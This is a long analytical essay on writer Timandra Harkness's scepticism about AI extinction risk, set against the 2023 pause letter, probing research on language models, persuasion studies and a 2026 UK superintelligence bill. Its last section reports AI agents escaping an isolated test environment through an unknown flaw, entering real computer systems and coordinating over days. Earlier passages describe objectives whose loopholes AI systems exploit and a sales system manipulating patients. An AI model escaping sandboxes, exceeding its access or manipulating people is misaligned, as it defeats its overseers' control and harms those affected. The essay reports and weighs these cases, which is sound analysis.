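# Timandra Harkness on claims that AI could cause catastrophe

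## Timandra Harkness and the warnings of 2023

Timandra Harkness is a British writer, broadcaster and comedian who covers data, statistics and technology. She doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) will end human life and wants people to focus on what they themselves decide to do with it. She made this case in an essay for the opinion website UnHerd (Harkness, 2023) and returned to it in a column there (Harkness, 2026). She wrote the 2023 essay in response to two public warnings from that spring. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter (the pause letter) calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) about the risk of human extinction from AI.

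### Harkness's work

Harkness wrote about data before she wrote about AI. Her first book, *Big Data: Does Size Matter?* (2016), explains to general readers what happens when organisations collect and link huge quantities of information about people. Kirkus Reviews called it "anecdote-laden" and picked out its examples of data that officials and companies use to monitor disease, predict crime and track shopping. Harkness advertised the book on her website with the question "Are you a data point or a human being?" She returned to a very similar question when she wrote about chatbots.

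Harkness co-presented all six seasons of *FutureProofing*, a BBC Radio 4 series on the ideas that may shape society's future. In *Radio*, she also mentions two series on how to argue better, *How to Disagree* and *Steelmanning* (the practice of putting an opponent's case at its strongest). She has long been interested in risk. She wrote and performed a comedy show on the mathematics of death with the mathematician Matt Parker, and made a podcast about what risk means to people from improvisers to volcanologists.

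Harkness lists in *Biography* a degree in mathematics and statistics and an MA in philosophy from Birkbeck College, London, which she completed in 2023. She sits on the council of the Royal Statistical Society and chairs the editorial board of its magazine, Significance. None of this is a background in building AI, and she has been open about this. The web page for the 2016 book has the line "Timandra writes comedy, not computer code." Her case against the warnings therefore depends on its arguments and on other people's evidence.

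### Some terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could survive an existential catastrophe but have no say over their future, ruled by machines or by whoever owned the machines. So a good argument that AI won't kill everybody doesn't rule out an existential catastrophe.

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, until it works as a chatbot. ChatGPT, from the company OpenAI, is built on such models, the newest of which in March 2023 was GPT-4.

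Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The idea is much older than today's chatbots. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quotes the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human minds far behind. He also thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

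### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, and newspapers reported on it a week later. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Research on existing systems could continue. The letter was vague about much else. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that it did not define a model's power or give a method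 of verification. The institute later answered that the total computation in a training run is a fair proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

In explaining why they wanted a halt, the signatories asked whether we should choose to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two questions come near existential risk. The demands on governments were broader still, and included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. Someone who feared deepfakes and gave no thought to superintelligence could have signed sincerely.

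More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when the press took up the story, and the institute now counts 31,810. Headlines focused on Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio and Russell also signed, as did Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building AI models. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, published on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, highlighted Seth Lazar and Huw Price. Pranksters had added some fake early names after the letter leaked before its embargo ended. The institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

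### The extinction statement

Ten weeks later the Center for AI Safety took almost the opposite approach in its *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories placed "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" among the world's priorities, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". That is nearly the whole text, which names one danger and requests no specific measure, not even a pause.

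The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the center had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message. Experts who disagreed about how AI might go wrong, or about the remedy, could all sign a 22-word statement. But because the statement is so broad, a signature doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, when it might come, or what he or she would give up to prevent it.

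More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, 30 May 2023, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, also signed. The third winner, Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Meta, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) conceded that no leaders from Meta had done so. Harkness's essay came out three days later. She quoted the sentence without its opening words, which made the global priority AI itself rather than the risk of extinction. The slip is small, since the essay is plainly about extinction.

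Both organisers insisted that they cared about present harms. In the press release, the center called it "crucial" to address damage that AI was already doing. The Future of Life Institute asked itself whether it was unconcerned about such harms, answered "Absolutely not", and listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among them. Such disclaimers are easy to make, but they do rule out the crudest version of the complaint that the organisers thought only of science fiction.

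### What became of the pause

Nobody paused, but Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate halt. He had wanted to make it safe for people who feared looking like Luddites to ask whether development should slow down. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had lost the battle over the pause but might be winning a longer one over public opinion. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the organisers had thrown away their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

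A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) admitted on the institute's behalf in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. Aguirre took comfort from a burst of regulation: an American executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter brought about, and the EU was drafting its act before the letter existed.

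The requests have since grown. In September 2025 the institute published a call to ban superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed it. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), published in July, Tegmark was still accusing the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff". On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026). Harkness's second UnHerd piece appeared a week later, prompted by a similar proposal in Britain.

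### Who thought what in 2023

Opinion on the two warnings fell roughly into three camps, though people strayed across the lines.

The most alarmed prominent writer was the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, Ferguson quotes Yudkowsky's *Time* essay of March 2023, which said that if superhuman AI were built under present conditions, the most likely outcome was that everyone on Earth would die. Tegmark's reasoning was less absolute. He relied on Alan Turing, who had expected in 1951 that machines able to outsmart people would end up in control, and added that developers' own estimates of when such machines would arrive had shrunk from decades to a year or two. Some people who warned of extinction wanted to stop the work, but others wanted to lead it. Altman signed the extinction statement and kept building AI, though he wanted licences for the largest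 models and an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy.

Others thought the machines of 2023 were nowhere near human ability. LeCun said so in almost those words, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks advised everyone to "calm down already"; Harkness quotes both with approval. But their position could be true of GPT-4 and false of later systems, which were the signatories' main worry. The computer scientist Andrew Ng also opposed the pause, but for different reasons. He valued what advanced AI was already doing in education and healthcare, and thought that only governments could enforce a halt, which would be "awful innovation policy".

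The third camp put present harms first. The pause letter's first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models, co-written by the linguist Emily Bender. Bender objected, as Kahn reported, that the harms had never come from "too powerful" AI but from the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories believed the danger was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, then harms already under way were more urgent. They added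 that, in any case, reckless or malicious people with AI's help would do damage long before a rogue machine could. Lazar, a philosopher, had himself signed the pause letter.

The choice is not so stark, because a person might think both that the danger is ten years off and that preparing for it takes ten years, which is close to what Hendrycks meant by putting guardrails in place early. But the suspicion behind the argument was widespread. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) traced some of the alarm to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future, and warned that a dogmatic believer would sacrifice the well-being of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. McLean (2024), in *Responsibility, care and repair in/of AI*, accused the technology industry of pointing to future threats while neglecting social and environmental harms it already causes.

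In 2023 Harkness's view of what AI could do was closest to those of LeCun and Brooks. Like Lazar and colleagues, she believed that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control".

### What Harkness wrote and what she chaired

The two UnHerd pieces are the main record of her views on catastrophe. Both are short opinion pieces written within days of the news they discuss, so their arguments are compressed and sometimes only hinted at. Her 2024 book *Technology Is Not the Problem* provides background to them. She also spoke at the event behind Hay Festival's *AI* (2024), where she and the futurist Mark Stevenson were interviewed by the environmentalist Martin Wright.

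Much of her public work on AI consists of chairing debates. Since 2016 she has chaired Data Debates, a series that the British Library runs with the Alan Turing Institute, and she has also chaired the library's later debates on AI. A chair questions the panel and brings in the audience, and need not agree with any of the speakers. The British Library's *AI Debate* page mentions people who see a potential for AI "to endanger our very humanity and existence", and See Tickets' *The AI Debates* refers to harm "of quite apocalyptic proportions". These phrases from the publicity describe what unnamed others believe, so they are not evidence that Harkness agrees or disagrees.

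Harkness and her co-presenter Leo Johnson visited Chernobyl and a NASA laboratory for "Apocalypse", an episode of BBC Radio 4's *FutureProofing*. According to the blurb, they would discover how AI might "accelerate the demise of humankind" and might also help people survive. The same caution applies here, because the blurb is promoting a programme and a presenter can explore an idea without endorsing it.

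In her UnHerd pieces, Harkness argues that large language models imitate human speech without understanding or intention, and that even a superintelligent AI is unlikely to end all human life. She thinks the alarm of 2023 owed much to companies that wanted a say in coming regulation, and to a culture with a low opinion of human beings and a taste for Armageddon. She says that AI systems have since begun to act with some initiative of their own, but that responsibility stays with the people who set them in motion. She thinks governments should hold users to account and strengthen vital infrastructure instead of trying to ban superintelligence.

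## The 2023 argument: what language models lack and why the alarm spread

Harkness (2023) opens with a recipe for "whipping up AI hysteria". The recipe is to find an inventor behind some impressive software and get them to call it dangerous, with bonus points for doing so in an open letter full of distinguished names. The pause letter is her first example and the extinction statement her second. The opening is funny, but she never says whether a six-month halt would have been wise or workable, so she doesn't address the case for a pause. She also leaves out the opening words of the extinction statement, about mitigating the risk, which contained the signatories' only request.

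Her real subject is why so many people were frightened, and she starts with the thing that frightened them.

### Embodiment, intention and truth

Harkness calls the programs smart and says they can give useful answers to factual questions, but it bothers her that their fluent text leads people to credit them with human qualities. In her view, a language model has no foundation for understanding language as humans do, because it has no body and no life among people. It also has no intentions. People use words to get things done with other people, and even a liar has to keep track of the truth. A model that produces a falsehood isn't lying, because it was never trying to be truthful.

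Philosophers made a similar case in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). The paper uses "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for truth, and applies the term to everything a language model produces, including output that happens to be correct.

Harkness asks, for example, in what sense a model could believe that Paris is in France, as some people say it does. A person who believes this has some idea of a city, a country and one being inside the other, and can see why "Frankfurt is in France" is false. A model, she argues, has no conception of a physical world for the words to match. It can only "believe", in her scare quotes, that "France" is the most probable way to finish "Paris is in…".

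She then compares the model to someone who learns Ancient Greek by memorising the spellings of the thousand most common words and working out the rules for combining them. This student might pass an exam if the questions resembled those in the textbook, but would not know what the answers meant. This is why such a model is nicknamed a "stochastic parrot": it imitates human talk one probable word at a time. The phrase comes from the 2021 paper by Bender and others that the pause letter cites.

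The comparison slightly understates what a language model has to work with. The student has a word list and a grammar, while the model has processed an enormous amount of writing, including many remarks about where Paris and Frankfurt are and how to travel between them. Experiments can help determine whether the model learns anything from that text beyond the probabilities of the next word.

### Maps inside the models

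Four months after the essay, Gurnee and Tegmark (the same Tegmark of the pause letter) looked for a literal map inside language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fed the names of 39,585 places into Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the long list of numbers that made up the model's internal state at the end of each name. Then they fitted a simple linear formula, known as a probe, to turn those numbers into latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they had held back. Success is usually measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average position. For the largest model, the probe scored 0.91. Similar probes scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

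This seems to count against Harkness's argument, but Gurnee and Tegmark interpreted it cautiously. A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. It can also learn geography that is then wrongly attributed to the model. If a model stored only the fact that a town was in France, the probe could learn where France is and place every French town in the middle of it. To check for this, they tested the probe on whole countries left out of its training. The error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where chance would give 0.5. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

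*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) pushed the doubt much further by rerunning the test without a language model. It used static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The only processing of a place name was to average the numbers for its words. This crude method still recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. It relied on mundane clues. Names of eastern places tend to appear near British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places near American universities.

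Llama-2 did better, even in its smallest version, but mostly by placing locations in the right country. Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed the middle of it, would score about 0.96. Within countries, the model separated north from south poorly, and its median error was about 760 kilometres, more than the distance from Paris to Frankfurt, which is under 500. Much of the celebrated map could therefore be a residue of how people write, as Harkness said. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't show that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

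Researchers can get better evidence by altering the map to see whether anything changes. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a part of a model's internal state that encodes where objects are in three-dimensional space. The researchers altered this part and found evidence that the model uses it to make predictions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) suggests how the two findings fit together. Regularities in how people use words produce maps and timelines inside models, which then use that kind of structure in their calculations. If this is right, Harkness drew too sharp a line between knowing which words go together and having some conception of what they are about, since a model that learns enough about how words go together may gain a little of that conception.

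It may be only a little. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies in which models fail at multi-step causal reasoning and lose track of changing situations, and describes the models as "often reactive rather than truly predictive".

### Whether a model can believe anything

Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied belief directly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They started from some philosophers' view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as rational and as having that belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a given player is the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and how a social science experiment turned out. They asked 16 questions about each case, some of which called for a probability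 and others for a decision or a bet.

The most capable models answered these very different questions consistently, which a mere parrot should not do. For each case, Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the rest. The predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models did much worse.

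By this standard the best models of 2026 have beliefs. Harkness would probably reject the standard, because later in the essay she objects to judging minds purely by behaviour. Her point about bodies also belongs to a respectable family of theories, called externalist, on which words get their meaning from a speaker's dealings with the world and with other speakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models get their representations from predicting text and not from "embodied action, social participation, or truth-governed inquiry", which externalists regard as decisive. Internalist theories look for meaning inside the system, and a language model may well satisfy one of those. Probing a model won't settle which kind of theory is right.

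Geoffrey Hinton took the opposite view. He told the New Statesman in June 2023 that ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and he dismissed LeCun's view that understanding requires acting on the world. "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists," he said, since they can't act on black holes. The joke is not quite an answer, because astrophysicists have spent their lives pushing and dropping things before they study black holes. Hinton himself conceded that handling objects changes your understanding of them a lot. In the abstract of an undated talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he calls the notion that language models are just stochastic parrots a "crazy idea".

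"Parrot" is a poor description of the best current models, whose answers are more consistent than the word suggests. But Harkness also made the narrower claim that a model doesn't understand language the way a person with a body and a life does, and these experiments don't refute that.

### Danger without understanding

Even if she is right that language models understand nothing, they aren't necessarily safe. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave Prospect the example of a machine instructed to sell more IVF treatment. It might learn to encourage people to put off having children, so that more of them would need IVF later. It could learn this with only a sales target and feedback about what works, without knowing what a child is.

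Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman that it was "irrelevant whether powerful AI systems are conscious or not", because a system can be both clueless and highly capable. Hassabis said in July 2022 that existing systems had not "one iota of consciousness or sentience", and ten months later he signed the extinction statement, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two positions either.

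Harkness has a better argument for calm. She says, almost in passing, that even the people most impressed by language models don't generally believe the models can form goals or act without human instruction. David Barber, who directs an AI centre at University College London, likewise told the New Statesman that nobody gives these systems the agency they would need to carry out the threats. This argument bears directly on danger, unlike the point about Ancient Greek. But it was about the systems of 2023, and Yoshua Bengio was already warning that autonomy was "just a layer" that somebody could add. By 2026 Harkness had accepted that AI systems show some agency.

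Her two sceptical experts, Brooks and LeCun, were talking about the AI of the day. LeCun thought the machines were "missing something big", because babies and animals understand how the world works and AI did not, but he had "no doubt that superhuman AI systems will eventually exist". He wasn't worried, because he expected engineers to give such systems objectives that would keep them from doing harm. Bengio's objection was about engineering and hardly depended on whether the machine understands anything. He replied that such objectives are very hard to write and that AI systems generally find the loopholes.

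Language models' lack of regard for truth can itself count as a danger. The philosopher Sarah Fisher examines the claim that language models are bullshitters and observes that, if the claim is correct, they are "distinctively dangerous discourse participants".

### Disinformation old and new

Harkness jokes about "Weapons of Mass Disinformation" with deepfake videos for warheads, but argues that people already spread wild untruths with much simpler tools. She says that audiences are more sceptical than they get credit for, and that the mass distribution of falsehoods has had little effect on elections. She thinks the collapse of trust in the media has deeper and more complex roots than technology.

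Harkness doesn't cite a study on elections, but she could have cited *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign and checked which posts from Russian accounts could have reached them. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

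People scrolled past those posts, whereas a chatbot can find out what you think and argue with you about it. Two large sets of experiments published in 2025 measured how well that works. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) had people talk to a chatbot campaigning for a candidate. Among some 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

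In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with information. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

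None of this shows that a chatbot has swung an election. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, which few undecided voters choose to do, and a shift of a few points on a survey scale doesn't show how anyone voted. Harkness's reading of past elections still looks sound. Her claim that AI poses no radically new problem looks weaker than it did in 2023, because earlier propagandists could not hold a separate argument with every voter at negligible cost. Being suspicious of fake videos does little to protect voters from a chatbot that can keep arguing and offer many claims, some of them false. Hinton remained worried about the fakes as well. Lofthouse (2024), in *We Might Be Doomed, But It’s Not a New Idea*, reports his prediction in an Oxford lecture that faked voices and videos would "wreak havoc in the public square".

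### A seat at the table

Harkness offers an explanation for why people would panic about language models if they are only parrots. She calls it cynical "but perhaps most compelling". Governments were about to regulate AI, and developers who sounded worried would look trustworthy and be consulted while officials wrote the rules. The European Union was drafting its AI Act and working with the United States on a voluntary code. Britain had published a white paper, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, reportedly wanted an "AI pact" with President Biden.

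The timing fits, since Altman and Hassabis met Sunak at Downing Street on 24 May 2023, according to the New Statesman, and the extinction statement came out six days later. The meeting also shows that they already had access to the government.

UnHerd ran Harkness's 2023 essay under the headline *The cynical hysteria around AI* and the subtitle "Why are tech billionaires pretending to be scared?" The subtitle is blunter than anything in her text. Harkness never says that anyone is pretending, and her argument doesn't require it, because an executive can be sincerely frightened and also notice that saying so is good for business.

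But a motive for making a claim doesn't affect whether the claim is true. It can be a reason to give someone's word less weight, and then it makes sense to ask people without that motive. Many of them had also signed the statement. Bengio was a professor in Montreal, and Hinton had resigned from Google two months earlier. Harkness herself describes the signatories as "350 scientists", which fits poorly with an explanation about entrepreneurs. Andrew Ng, who saw no meaningful risk of extinction, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that the signatories included scientists he really respected, and he named Bengio and Hinton.

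Commercial motives are also too easy to find to discredit either side. The organisers of *The AI apocalypse*, a 2023 debate at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, relayed two conflicting explanations for the pause letter: that Microsoft was using the alarm to build hype around AI, and that the alarm was a trick by Microsoft's rivals to stop the company getting too far ahead. People who were not alarmed had interests too. Harkness introduces LeCun as a winner of the Turing Award without mentioning his job at Meta, which did not want to be stopped from building AI. That is no reason to dismiss what he said about babies and animals, and Hassabis deserves the same treatment.

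### Behaviourism and a taste for Armageddon

Harkness says commercial interests are not "the sole driver" of the apocalyptic front pages, which also reflect what we have come to think of ourselves. She sets out two pictures of human beings. In one, language expresses our agency in a world we share, and each of us can form purposes and start new projects with other people. On this view, a machine that predicts words is very far from human. In the other picture, which she calls behaviourist, language is a structure we take part in almost incidentally, and minds emerge from behaviour we control less than we like to think. If people are like that, a chatbot might well be close to matching us.

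She also points to a cultural "taste for Armageddon", for a threat so large that people no longer have to weigh one value against another. The coverage that week partly supports her. BBC Radio 4 asked in its blurb for *AI and human extinction* whether we should "start prepping for a Terminator-style takeover", and UnHerd illustrated Harkness's own essay with a picture from *Terminator*.

Her main witness is Hinton. At an Institute of Philosophy conference that week, she heard him explain why he expected AI to match human thought soon. She reports that his underlying reason was doubt that our inner, subjective experience makes us special. She asked him whether AI could become afraid of humans, as he was afraid of AI, and he answered that it would have good reason to be, given our history as a species. The event was probably the two-day workshop in AI&Humanity's *ChatGPT and other creative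 rivals*, whose list of speakers does not include Hinton, so the exchange rests on her account. Her account is consistent with his other remarks. He told an audience in Cambridge that spring that there is nothing special about people, "other than to other people", and he told the New Statesman that there is no "inner theatre" in the mind.

Harkness describes Hinton's picture of humans fairly, but the picture doesn't explain his alarm very well. He had spent his career trying to build a brain out of artificial neurons, and as late as 2015 he thought AI would not match the real one until at least 2070. By his own account, his estimate of how fast the machines were improving changed in 2023. Bengio was telling people to set aside their fears in 2017, and ChatGPT later changed his mind. LeCun built neural networks alongside both of them and also expected superhuman machines, but he was not afraid.

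Harkness took Hinton's answer to her question as a sign that we think so little of ourselves that we see humanity as "a planet-infesting threat". Hinton may have meant only that a greater intelligence could displace us. When he spoke to the New Statesman, he mentioned the Neanderthals, who were doing well enough until a slightly better form of intelligence came along.

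## The 2026 argument: accountability and resilience instead of a ban

Harkness returned to the subject in a short column for UnHerd on 10 September 2026, two days after a bill to ban superintelligence reached Parliament. She was more worried about AI than she had been in 2023. She wrote of its "prodigious growth" and imagined AI systems hacking a national institution or bringing transport to a halt. But she still thought human extinction unlikely, and she opposed the bill.

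Harkness first argues that even a superintelligent AI probably could not end all human life, since people have survived earthquakes, famines, plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. But she thinks AI is starting to show agency, though not consciousness. Given a simple task, it appears to use its initiative, "with no regard for human laws or morals". She says responsibility for the results will lie with the people who set it in motion, so governments should make users accountable and write laws for specific uses, such as AI that takes doctors' notes or analyses scans, which the medicines regulator wanted better regulated. She calls attempts to prevent increasingly autonomous AI "futile", and wants governments to make sure that vital infrastructure can withstand unforeseen problems.

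In 2023, Harkness's best reason for calm was that language models had no intentions and did nothing without instructions. She has now given up part of that argument. She has also dropped the suggestion that those sounding the alarm want to influence regulation. Her case therefore depends far more on the survival argument.

### A resignation and a bill

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Harkness's summary omits "some" and attributes the belief to "those developing the technology".

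Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and it seems unlikely to have been one, since he was attacking his employer as he quit. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

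UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists a motion on artificial superintelligence from Labour MP Alex Sobel for the same day. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted Sobel's bill.

The draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. Developing one deliberately or recklessly would be a crime. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could have to pay £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

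The draft also covers the steps that might lead to such a system. The government would monitor large supplies of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their models' ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Anyone who let AI carry out much of AI research without human approval at each stage would face the same penalties as someone who built a superintelligence.

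This could affect work already under way. The Labour MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham replied by quoting a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute confirmed that companies were using AI to build their next models, but said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

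The bill has little chance of becoming law. Private members' bills very rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). This one never had the government's support, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were open to narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham on 11 September asking him to change his mind. Parliament had scheduled the next debate for 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the end of November, Burnham adopted some of the campaigners' language but not their ban, urging nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

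### What survival can prove

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural hazards. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, p, the chance of surviving for t years is (1 − p)^t. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural hazards had carried a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been below one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the real risk is probably lower than that too.

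Harkness is therefore right about volcanoes, floods and ice ages. But her list also includes nuclear bombs, which people have lived with for only 81 years. Even if nuclear weapons had carried an appalling 1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity, we would still have had a 44 per cent chance of being here today. If we again rule out only risks that would have left us less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving, we can't exclude any annual risk below about 1 in 36.

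Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence for even a year, so our survival to date puts no limit on the risk from one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said that their result offers no guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear age. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he says the world has so far escaped nuclear catastrophe through statecraft, luck and "occasionally the narrowest of margins". He adds that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off.

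Harkness could make a better case from the difficulty of killing everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Extinction by any of these routes would be an immense undertaking because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. An AI system would need extinction as its objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and some way to keep running with nobody left to maintain it. The researchers found no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they couldn't rule one out, particularly through disease or the climate.

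This supports "unlikely" much better than a list of past disasters does, because it deals with the actual obstacles. But human analysts can only assess methods they have thought of, and a superintelligence might think of others.

Neither argument deals much with existential catastrophes that people would survive, such as losing control of their country to a machine, which is largely what Sobel's bill is about.

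### Who answers for an AI agent

The agency that Harkness describes had been in the news all summer. The day before Sobel's speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) said that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported agents doing things their operators never intended. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Others got into real computer systems, and in one case hundreds of agents coordinated over several days.

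All of this happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the models had been told they were in a simulation and still treated their environment as one after they reached the real internet. So the incidents are good evidence of agency in Harkness's sense, but much weaker evidence that AI systems want to escape.

Harkness says that the cybersecurity failures that had caused major damage so far were the work of human hackers and scammers, sometimes helped by "rudimentary AI tools". Narayan's account doesn't contradict this, since it describes break-ins but no major disruption. But the tools were already well past rudimentary. Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests, published in May, in which the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well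 ahead of that trend. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a November cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such an attack still fits Harkness's description, provided that people were directing it.

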